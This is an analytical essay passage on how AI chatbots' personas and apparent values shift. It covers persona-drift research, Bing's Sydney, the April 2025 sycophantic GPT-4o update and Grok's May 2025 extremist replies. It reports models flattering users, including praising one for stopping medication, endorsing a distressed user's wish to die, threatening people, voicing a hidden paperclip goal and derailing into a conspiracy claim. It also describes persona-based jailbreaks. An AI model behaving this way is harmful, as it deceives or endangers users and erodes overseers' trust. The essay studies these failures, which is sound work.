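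Real models may not follow this arithmetic, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of it, in which post-training only shifts such odds, goes somewhat too far. There is decent evidence for the looser claim that the Assistant is built from characters the model already knew. Anthropic's researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover that Claude's post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers some further support, reporting that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could detect emotional content equally well before and after post-training.

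A commenter on the essay objected that most of its evidence came after the fact, and that Marks and colleagues could have told an equally plausible story if the results had come out the other way. The objection was about emergent misalignment, and one of them gave a fair reply on that subject. But the objection has some force for Sydney, since role play would have explained a dull chatbot just as easily.

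### Finding the Assistant inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (the "B" stands for billions of weights). As a model processes text, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research had found that traits such as sycophancy often correspond to a direction in that space, and the team wanted to know whether the Assistant also corresponded to a direction they could measure.

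They drew up 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost, bard and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which made 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character. The team discarded those that were not and averaged the activations over the rest. This gave one point for each role, or two if the model played it fully in some answers and only partly in others. For comparison, they also collected the model's answers to the same questions when it was not playing a role.

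Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The roles' positions along it were very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The ordinary Assistant was close to the sober end, just 0.03 away on a scale where the most extreme roles mark 0 and 1. On the other leading directions, it was somewhere in the middle. The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average over all the fully played roles.

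To check that the axis causally affects behaviour, the team pushed the activations along it while the models were writing. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When pushed away from the Assistant end, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A harder push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis also seems to exist before post-training. When the team pushed pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant end and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", they wrote more about supportive professions such as therapy and consulting, and less about religious callings. One would expect this from the persona selection model.

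### Which conversations cause drift

The team then tracked the models' positions on the axis during conversations about four subjects: coding, writing, emotional support of the kind people seek from a therapist, and philosophy about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. One of three frontier models played the user, without trying to trick the model being tested. Coding and writing kept all three tested models close to the Assistant. The therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved them well away from it, regardless of which model played the user.

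Models drifted when the user pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their experience was like, asked for writing in a particular literary voice, or confided something painful. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept them where they were. The content of the latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. This fits poorly with the idea that drift builds up turn by turn during a quarrel. A single provocative message can apparently cause much of the drift at once, although what a user writes in the tenth turn depends on the nine before it.

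Moving away from the Assistant does not by itself make a model harmful. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second, using 2,750 different openings. Qwen very rarely gave a harmful answer when it was near the Assistant end. Harmful answers were moderately correlated with distance from the Assistant (0.39 to 0.52), but much depended on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon was more harmful.

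### Holding a model in place

If drift causes the harm, preventing it should help. The team's method, activation capping, puts a floor under the model's position on the axis while it writes:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far along the axis the activation lies, and τ is the floor. The minimum is zero when ⟨h, v⟩ is above τ, so h stays the same, but when ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The team set τ at about the position of an average Assistant answer and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

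They tested this on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a persona. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results are probably a little overstated, since the team picked the settings that did best on these same measures. Prompts of this type had originally worked between 65 and 88 per cent of the time, so many still succeeded after the reduction.

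The replayed conversations are more relevant to Sydney. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was waking up. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept pushing, its position on the axis fell, and it ended up calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" while the user's family worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The team then reran the conversations with the same weights and user messages, but with the cap in place. Qwen stayed measured, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. A few replays can't show how often capping would work, but they are good evidence that the position on the axis affected the models' responses.

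Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model towards the Assistant's region of the space but "only loosely tethers" it there, so the Assistant is not hard to leave. In one conversation, the tether still seemed to have some effect. Qwen had accepted a role as a broker of insider information and was giving unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it moved back towards the Assistant, and when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns.

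These were not frontier models, they did no step-by-step reasoning before answering, and other models played their users. But drift also occurs in other models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which an older Llama model, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. The best evidence on current products comes from *ContextEcho* (2026). Ding, Yu and colleagues took a real programming session of 9,643 steps, stopped it at 12 points and asked 23 models an unrelated question, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that typically said it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length might answer "Python" after the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for resemblance to the standard assistant's replies, 17 of the 23 models lost at least 0.3 points. In a later round in September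 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

The shift was already present at the earliest point Ding and colleagues measured, and it did not grow afterwards. A short reminder that the model was an AI without preferences removed most of it. The size of the shift is uncertain because it depends on which model does the scoring. When the scores of five judges were pooled across all 57 sessions, the shift was only about 1 per cent of the scale. Ding and colleagues say they measured tone and make no claim about a hidden persona, and a coding assistant saying it likes Python is very different from how Sydney behaved.

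### Whether anything stands behind the persona

Shanahan and colleagues thought a persona's conduct reveals very little about the model that produces it. They wrote that users who coax threats out of a chatbot learn that its training text includes unpleasant characters, and do not uncover a being with its own agenda. In their view, the model has no true voice beneath its characters and is "role-play all the way down". Marks and colleagues call the general position the operating system view, because it holds that the model runs its characters much as a computer runs programs. On this view, only the characters pursue goals.

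The opposing view takes its name from the shoggoth, a shapeless monster that internet cartoons show holding up a smiling mask. On this view, the model has its own, possibly very strange, aims. It plays the Assistant because doing so serves those aims, and it could one day stop. Marks and colleagues describe several positions in between. A model might have no aims beyond a crude habit of switching to whichever persona earned the most reward. Or the aims might belong to the plot rather than to any character, as when a story leads to a helpful machine going bad even though the machine never plans to.

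Some of the evidence favours the operating system view. Outside the format of a chat, post-trained models mostly behave as if they had no aims. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it treated the words as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. In one exception, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a task Claude likes and one it strongly dislikes. In one version, it made the coin land on the task it liked 88 per cent of the time and on the other 1 per cent. The same preference appeared across 50 variants, while the pre-trained model was typically close to even. Claude was writing the user's words at that point, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow influenced the user's text.

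A believer in the shoggoth can say that the model itself has acquired the preferences, while a defender of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides the matter, and that seems right. They also expect that heavier post-training could make aims outside any persona more likely. A commenter on their essay went further and argued that the distinction between the Assistant and the model breaks down under enough reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable concern about the models of 2026, but much less relevant to Bing's, which may have had little or no reinforcement learning.

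Suppose first that the characters have all the agency. Then Sydney had values in roughly the way Hamlet does. While a conversation lasted, the character cared about its secret rules and resented correction, and knowing this helps predict its next line. The model had only a tendency to produce such a character. Chalmers ties quasi-desires to single threads of conversation, so on his view the Sydney that declared its love for Roose and the one that threatened von Hagen would be separate entities.

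If instead the model had aims of its own, Sydney's threats would be poor evidence of them, just as an actor's lines are poor evidence of what the actor wants. They would be even poorer evidence if those aims were alien, because there would be no reason for alien aims to resemble anything a person would say, and the threats read very much like the words of a person who feels insulted. Evidence of aims in the model itself would be conduct that served the same end across many characters and subjects, which the working definition of a value also requires. Screenshots of one angry character can't show that on either view.

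### How well persona drift fits Sydney

Persona drift fits Roose's long conversation very well. He invited Sydney to explore a shadow self, the kind of message that caused the most drift in Lu and colleagues' models. Sydney's replies became theatrical, as the models' replies did when the team pushed them far from the Assistant persona. Sydney's declaration of love also resembles Qwen's promise to an isolated and unhappy user, "I will be with you forever". Microsoft's remedy of clearing the transcript after five turns is also a sensible way to limit drift.

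Persona drift is a poor explanation for the *Avatar* quarrel and the quick suspicion over ASCII art, because both began with ordinary requests, the kind that kept the laboratory models in character. The early shift that Ding and colleagues found weakens this objection only slightly, because it followed a long stretch of real work and involved nothing like hostility. Sydney also contradicted people and told them off, whereas the models in the case studies of ordinary conversations that went wrong became too agreeable, endorsing delusions and encouraging people to withdraw from their families.

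The word "drift" also implies a settled character to drift from. Bing may not have had one, especially if its model had missed the training from human feedback that ChatGPT received. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes nostalgebraist's argument that even ordinary post-training leaves the assistant an underspecified character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training text. OpenAI built Bing's model before ChatGPT came out, so its pre-training presumably included no accounts of a popular and polite chatbot, though it would have included many stories about machines that turn on their makers. On this reading, Sydney was how Bing's assistant behaved when someone provoked it, rather than a departure from an established character.

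*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the system prompt alone created Sydney's character. Milička and Bednářová gave the leaked Bing prompt to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offers to developers. They write that the prompt cannot recreate the original Sydney on these models, because Bing used other versions that are no longer available. This is only weak evidence that the prompt was not enough, because they asked for children's stories rather than provoking the models, and the leaked prompt may lack the example conversations that Parakhin hinted at. They attribute Sydney to a combination of a long, strange prompt, probably imperfect training and a badly chosen sampling method, the rule by which the serving software picks each next word. They suspect that the sampling caused Sydney's habit of repeating a phrase with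 small variations. If so, part of what readers took for an obsessive personality came from a software setting.

Most plausibly, Bing's weights and prompt together produced a touchy, weakly established character, and long or probing conversations made it drift further. Persona drift explains how the long conversations went, but the training and the prompt have to explain why the character that emerged so easily was hostile. None of this requires a change of values, since nothing suggests that the weights changed between a polite Bing and a rude one. The possibility that hostility was a value in the weights from the start is harder to rule out. But many people used the chatbot for days without trouble, and it mostly became hostile when someone corrected it or brought up its rules. That looks more like a narrow disposition than one that holds across topics and personas.

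This is all reasoning by analogy. Lu and colleagues' models were not GPT-4, had no search tool and talked to simulated users. They had also been through full post-training. If anything, that strengthens the comparison, because a less thoroughly trained model would presumably leave its assigned character more easily. But even this is not certain, since Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some forms of training from human feedback made models express a stronger wish for self-preservation.

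### Sydney in later training data

Sydney's transcripts spread across social networks, blogs and newspapers, and from there into the text companies used to train later models. To see what those models had learned about the character, Milička and Bednářová had 12 models from five companies write fables about pairs of animals, with a hidden meaning such as the coexistence of humans and AI. Each model wrote with no system prompt, with the old Bing prompt, and with a prompt that read only "You are Sydney". This last prompt gives only a name, so anything a model adds to the character must come from its training.

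The models could imitate Sydney. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote as Sydney, it had two animals confess their fears to each other in the same strings of short, parallel sentences that the original Sydney used. In 2023 this pattern probably came from a software error in sampling, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not have. Later models reproduce the pattern as part of Sydney's style.

This shows that models can imitate Sydney on request, but not that the transcripts changed how any model behaves when nobody mentions Sydney. Milička and Bednářová leave it to others to compare the Sydney stories with the ordinary ones. Some models resisted playing Sydney under the old Bing prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was Claude before writing its fable, and Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests.

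Marks and colleagues write that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current ones, but they report no experiment on Sydney. The closest experiment tested text about AI in general. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding text about misbehaving AI to a model's pre-training raised its rate of misaligned choices on one set of questions from 45 to 51 per cent, while adding text about well-behaved AI cut the rate to 9 per cent. Training text about AI can therefore change a model's behaviour, though in that experiment the bad examples had a much smaller effect than the good ones. Measuring the effect of Sydney's transcripts would require training the same model with and without them.

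## The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

ChatGPT offers a much better comparison than Bing, which had no well-behaved earlier chatbot to compare with Sydney. In April 2025 OpenAI changed a model that people already knew well, and three days later it began reversing the change. OpenAI also explained what it thought had gone wrong in training, which neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has done for Bing.

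### What the new version wrote

One Reddit user showed GPT-4o a business plan for selling literal "shit on a stick". The model called the idea genius and praised the user for thinking through production, safety and marketing. According to the title of the user's post, the model also recommended investing $30,000. Willison quotes the reply at length in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

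Some replies concerned more serious matters. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for deciding to stop taking their medication. In another, it seemed to reassure a user who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model praised one user for noticing its flattery and gave affirmations to another who pretended to have an eating disorder.

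As with Bing, people shared these replies because they were absurd or alarming, so the examples don't show how common such answers were. But this time the developer, OpenAI, confirmed that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

### From the rollout to the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle, and its release notes gave few details.

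Complaints began right away. OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version, and by Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week, and then a longer postmortem on 2 May.

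### How approval became a reward

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to its training separately, combines them into a single model, and evaluates the result before launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined.

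The change to user feedback added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer at that moment. Someone who has just proposed a bad business plan may prefer to hear that it is good, while a stranger rating the same answer has no pride invested in the plan. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, relays an argument by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that preference labels from users themselves cause sycophancy.

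OpenAI believes that the combined changes also weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For illustration, suppose that an answer's total reward is

R = (1 − a)P + aT

where P is the primary score, T is a score for users' approval, and a is the share of the total that approval receives. Imagine a candid answer to a bad plan with P = 0.8 and T = 0.5, and a flattering answer with P = 0.6 and T = 0.9. If approval doesn't count at all, the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The two draw level when a reaches one third, and beyond that point flattery earns more.

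Suppose two adjustments each raise a by 0.2. With either one alone, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training then makes flattery more likely. Engineers who tested the adjustments separately would have seen nothing wrong with either. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real ones, but they show how changes that look harmless individually could together make a model more flattering.

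OpenAI is less clear about what was new. In its initial statement, it described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it normally shapes a model, and blamed the April problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the postmortem, it called the feedback signal an addition. Willison was surprised that the company appeared to be using the data this way for the first time, having collected it for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used the same data before in some other form. The head of its Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said more vaguely on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

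OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company has access to the training records. But it made the diagnosis within a week of the failure and worded it cautiously. The most direct test would be to train the same model again without the thumbs data and measure how much of the flattery disappeared. OpenAI has not published such a test, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed compared with the other changes.

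### HH and GG

Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the *New York Times* how the update had got through OpenAI's checks. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

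The Model Behavior team also tried HH and thought it felt off. They thought it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and was far too approving of users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem before launch, but in both, OpenAI released HH because its metrics looked good.

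Those numbers were a poor check on the training because HH had learned partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of ratings. If users' ratings favor flattery in training, they will probably favor it in the test too. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before launch, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

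When OpenAI withdrew HH, it returned to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says instead that OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024. The *Times* account is more likely to be right, since it comes from employees and explains the choice.

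Other evidence suggests that the flattery had been growing before April. In *Personality and Persuasion*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, describes a steady trend, with GPT-4o already far more sycophantic than OpenAI's o3 before the update. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and they describe the chatbot as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer. HH was in service for only about four days, so it can't account for all of that. In April, OpenAI undid a sharp increase in GPT-4o's existing tendency to flatter, but the tendency remained.

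### What the prompt could fix

For a few days, it seemed that a sentence in the system prompt might have caused all the flattery. Willison published a comparison of leaked prompts from before and after Sunday night's patch. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone over the conversation and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI encouraged this explanation when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had found an "antidote".

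Willison at first chose to believe that the line about vibes was responsible, but later added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the flattery surged. If so, it can't explain the surge by itself. As Lambert stresses, the April update introduced a new set of weights and didn't just edit the system prompt.

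The old prompt line may still have made matters worse by interacting with the model's new weights. A model trained to be more flattering could follow "match the user's vibe" by echoing the user's excitement about a terrible idea, where an earlier version would only have copied the user's informal tone.

OpenAI could in principle measure this interaction, because it seems to have served all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts within a week.

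| | Old system prompt | Patched system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GG, the March weights | Until the rollout of 24 and 25 April | After the rollback |
| HH, the April weights | From the rollout until Sunday night | From Sunday night until the rollback finished |

The table assumes that OpenAI kept one prompt through the rollout and another through the rollback. McLaughlin's remark casts some doubt on the first assumption, since the launch may have come with other changes to the prompt. On the second, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production, but doesn't give the wording. If both assumptions hold, someone with the conversation logs could estimate the rate of flattery in each cell, which OpenAI has not published, and divide the shift between the weights, the prompt and their interaction.

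OpenAI's publications suggest that the patch helped but was not enough. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that the new prompt mitigated "much of the negative impact", but it started the rollback the next day. It also wrote in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than changes in post-training. An instruction to avoid flattery can fairly reliably remove the word "genius" from a reply. It may have less effect on how readily a model approves of a decision, since a model can endorse a bad plan in sober language.

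Persona drift and serving faults are much weaker explanations. Persona drift develops over a long conversation, but users got absurd praise for simple questions about business ideas. A serving fault would have produced errors with no common pattern, but these errors all favoured the user.

### Whether the rollback fixed ChatGPT

After the rollback, Anna Stewart of CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that she might be one metaphorically, but that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". That is sensible, but one answer can't show that the problem had gone, and most people would not consider the question a hard test.

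Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy. He also asked what those tests would have shown, and whether ChatGPT was now fixed.

Both questions are hard because sycophancy takes several forms, and a test of one can miss the others. Willison quotes the AI researcher Sam Bowman citing a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, which used the word for answers to subjective questions that flatter the user's stated beliefs. Researchers can test for this by asking a model the same political question on behalf of a conservative and a progressive and checking whether its answer changes. HH might have done reasonably well on such a test and still told a user who had stated no belief that a soggy cereal cafe had potential. A test of business advice would miss a model that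 encourages someone who is angry with their sister.

The rollback also left no clean baseline for answering Adler's questions. If GG was already too flattering, finding no difference between ChatGPT in May and ChatGPT in early April would not show that the product was fine. Testers would need a standard that did not depend on an earlier version, such as the share of bad plans that the model calls good.

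Outsiders can no longer run these tests on the original weights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, notes that the most recent fixed snapshot OpenAI has provided dates from 20 November 2024. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and on the 17th of that month removed the developers' version that had followed the chatbot's updates. The November snapshot is older than both HH and GG, so only OpenAI can compare the two.

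### A value or a habit of style

Training can teach a chatbot a mannerism, such as ChatGPT's later habit of mentioning goblins, without changing what it recommends. Deleting the compliments from HH's replies is one way to test whether its flattery was only a mannerism. Without them, the "shit on a stick" reply still includes the advice to spend $30,000, and the medication reply still supports a decision that could be dangerous. In both cases the update seems to have affected the chatbot's judgment as well as its tone.

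OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that the model aimed to please "not just as flattery, but also as validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that it reinforced negative emotions. Telling users that their doubts are justified or that they are right to be furious is not a compliment, but it resembles the praise for bad business ideas because the model sides with whatever the user brings to the conversation.

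That is a broad disposition, and the reward signal could easily have produced it. Users press thumbs-up when a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel as well as when it compliments them, so a signal based on approval would reward agreement across many subjects. The persona selection model gives another reason to expect breadth, since a more ingratiating Assistant character would tend to agree with people's resentments as well as their ideas. In laboratory experiments, narrow training has also changed a model's behavior broadly, which makes such a spread less surprising.

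Another possibility is that the praise and the emotional validation had separate causes. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Sonnet had one internal feature for sycophantic praise and another for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind. (A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a recognisable concept.) If GPT-4o had a similar arrangement, the update might have strengthened two narrower habits at once, which would have looked much the same to users.

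Sycophancy may also vary by topic. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of them. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. These figures are for a different company's model, but they suggest why a few screenshots are a poor guide to how widespread a model's sycophancy is. A model may flatter people mostly on questions with no agreed answer, and hardly at all when they ask it to check a sum.

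For HH there are no comparable figures by topic, and nobody has reported whether it flattered people while playing another character. The definition of a value requires both kinds of evidence. The Sunday patch worked, but that doesn't settle the matter either, since a prompt can hide a value. Still, HH is a much better candidate for a change of values than Sydney was, because a change in the weights produced the shift, and the replies users posted and OpenAI's own list together cover business plans, emotions and impulsive decisions. GG already had the same tendency, though, so the update only made it stronger. On this reading, pleasing the user counted for more, relative to candour, than it had in March.

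Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted it to have. It's fair to say that HH departed from what OpenAI intended, because the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and the company shipped a sycophantic model anyway. But the mismatch alone doesn't show whether HH had acquired aims of its own, as some people would say, or only a habit. The same is true of Bing, which Hubinger had called misaligned on the same grounds.

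Evidence of a goal would be conduct that served the same end by different means in different situations. The most suggestive detail is HH's reported eagerness to keep conversations going. In this respect, HH resembles the model Marks and colleagues imagined, which learns to keep each user engaged by whatever persona works. OpenAI had also picked HH from the final candidates partly because people came back to it. But choosing one version out of a handful is a much weaker pressure than training a model on whether users return each day, and a model that simply agrees with everyone would also keep people talking.

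### The reversal in GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, having deliberately trained it to be less sycophantic. The company had models respond to conversations representative of real use, scored each response for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. A different reward signal had probably made GPT-4o more flattering in April.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test messages (lower is better) |
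|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

The fast version, which replaced GPT-4o for most questions, scored 64 per cent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy. OpenAI also randomly sampled responses from early A/B tests with real users and found that sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in responses to free users, and 75 per cent less common in responses to paid users, than with the latest GPT-4o.

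These are large reductions, and the live figures matter most because they come from people's ordinary conversations rather than messages OpenAI chose to elicit bad answers. But OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a fall of 69 per cent could mean from 10 per cent of responses to about 3, or from 1 per cent to about 0.3. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o as it stood that summer, not with HH. And if the evaluation used the same kind of score as the training, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the sycophancy the scorer detects while keeping subtler forms.

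Evidence from outside the company reduces that worry. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still did badly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. These results suggest that the training changed more than how often the model complimented users.

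The new reward signal may not have caused all of the drop in sycophancy. GPT-5 was a new model, so its pre-training, the rest of its post-training and its system prompt may also have contributed. OpenAI could isolate the signal's effect by training a version of GPT-5 without the sycophancy score, but it has not reported doing so.

Many users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes complaints that the new model had forgotten their earlier rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said the old model had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users.

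The complaints are indirect evidence that training on a sycophancy score also reduced warmth. Warmth differs from sycophancy, since a good doctor can be kind and still deliver bad news, but a scorer that penalises unearned praise may also penalise some harmless friendliness. Users who are used to constant approval may also find ordinary candour cold. Nobody has published measurements showing how much each effect contributed to the complaints.

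By mid-October, Altman was promising a version of ChatGPT with more of the behaviour people had liked in GPT-4o, and customers could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The April update had won its A/B test on a similar measure, so the company again had a commercial reason to prefer the kind of behaviour it had just trained out of the model.

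### "Someone else"

When users say that an update replaced a friend with a stranger, this does not necessarily show that the model's values changed. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of such reactions, in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums devoted to ChatGPT and to Replika, an app that offers AI companions. The posts came from the 30 days before and after a major change to each product. The changes were the release of GPT-5 in ChatGPT and the sudden removal of erotic role play from Replika in February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors.

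A language model classified the feelings expressed in each post, and two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people in total. Negative posts rose from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum and from 13 to 38 per cent on Replika's. ChatGPT's users reacted mostly with anger and surprise, which peaked immediately and faded fairly quickly, though negative posts stayed above their earlier level for the whole month. Replika's users reacted mostly with sadness, which lasted longer. People on both forums wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

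De Freitas cautions that Reddit users are self-selected, are more likely than others to be heavy users, and may not represent the public. The study also measured the language of posts, not anyone's clinical condition. Within those limits, it is good evidence that an update can feel like the loss of a relationship.

The strength of users' reactions is poor evidence about what happened inside the model. Replika's users reacted more strongly to losing one function than ChatGPT's users did to the replacement of an entire model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if deeper changes caused stronger reactions. Differences in the users and circumstances are a better explanation. People go to Replika for intimacy, whereas many use ChatGPT for work. OpenAI had also announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users discovered the change after it had happened.

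Users are often right that something has changed. In April 2025 they noticed a problem within hours that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, and they could support their complaints with replies that anyone could read and judge. But a chatbot can seem like someone else because of new weights, a new system prompt, a deleted memory or a blocked topic, and these causes can look the same to the user.

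## Grok's extremist posts, May and July 2025

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 mainly on training, while xAI attributed Grok's two best-known failures of that year, in May and July, to the chatbot's instructions. xAI made its strongest claim about July, writing that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If that is right, Grok's values did not change. The evidence from May fits xAI's explanation well, but the July posts are hard to explain unless the model's weights played a larger part than xAI acknowledged.

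### One topic in every reply

Musk owns both xAI and the social network X. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. The model's input includes the post, its thread and whatever the bot finds by searching. People can also talk to Grok privately, and the private version often answers differently.

On 14 May 2025 the public Grok bot began raising "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of organised killing, in replies to posts about other things. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples that include questions about a wrestling match and about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then delivered a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking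 About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok apologised to users who complained, then wrote more about South Africa. CNBC reproduced the behaviour, so the screenshots were not a hoax. The behaviour stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted.

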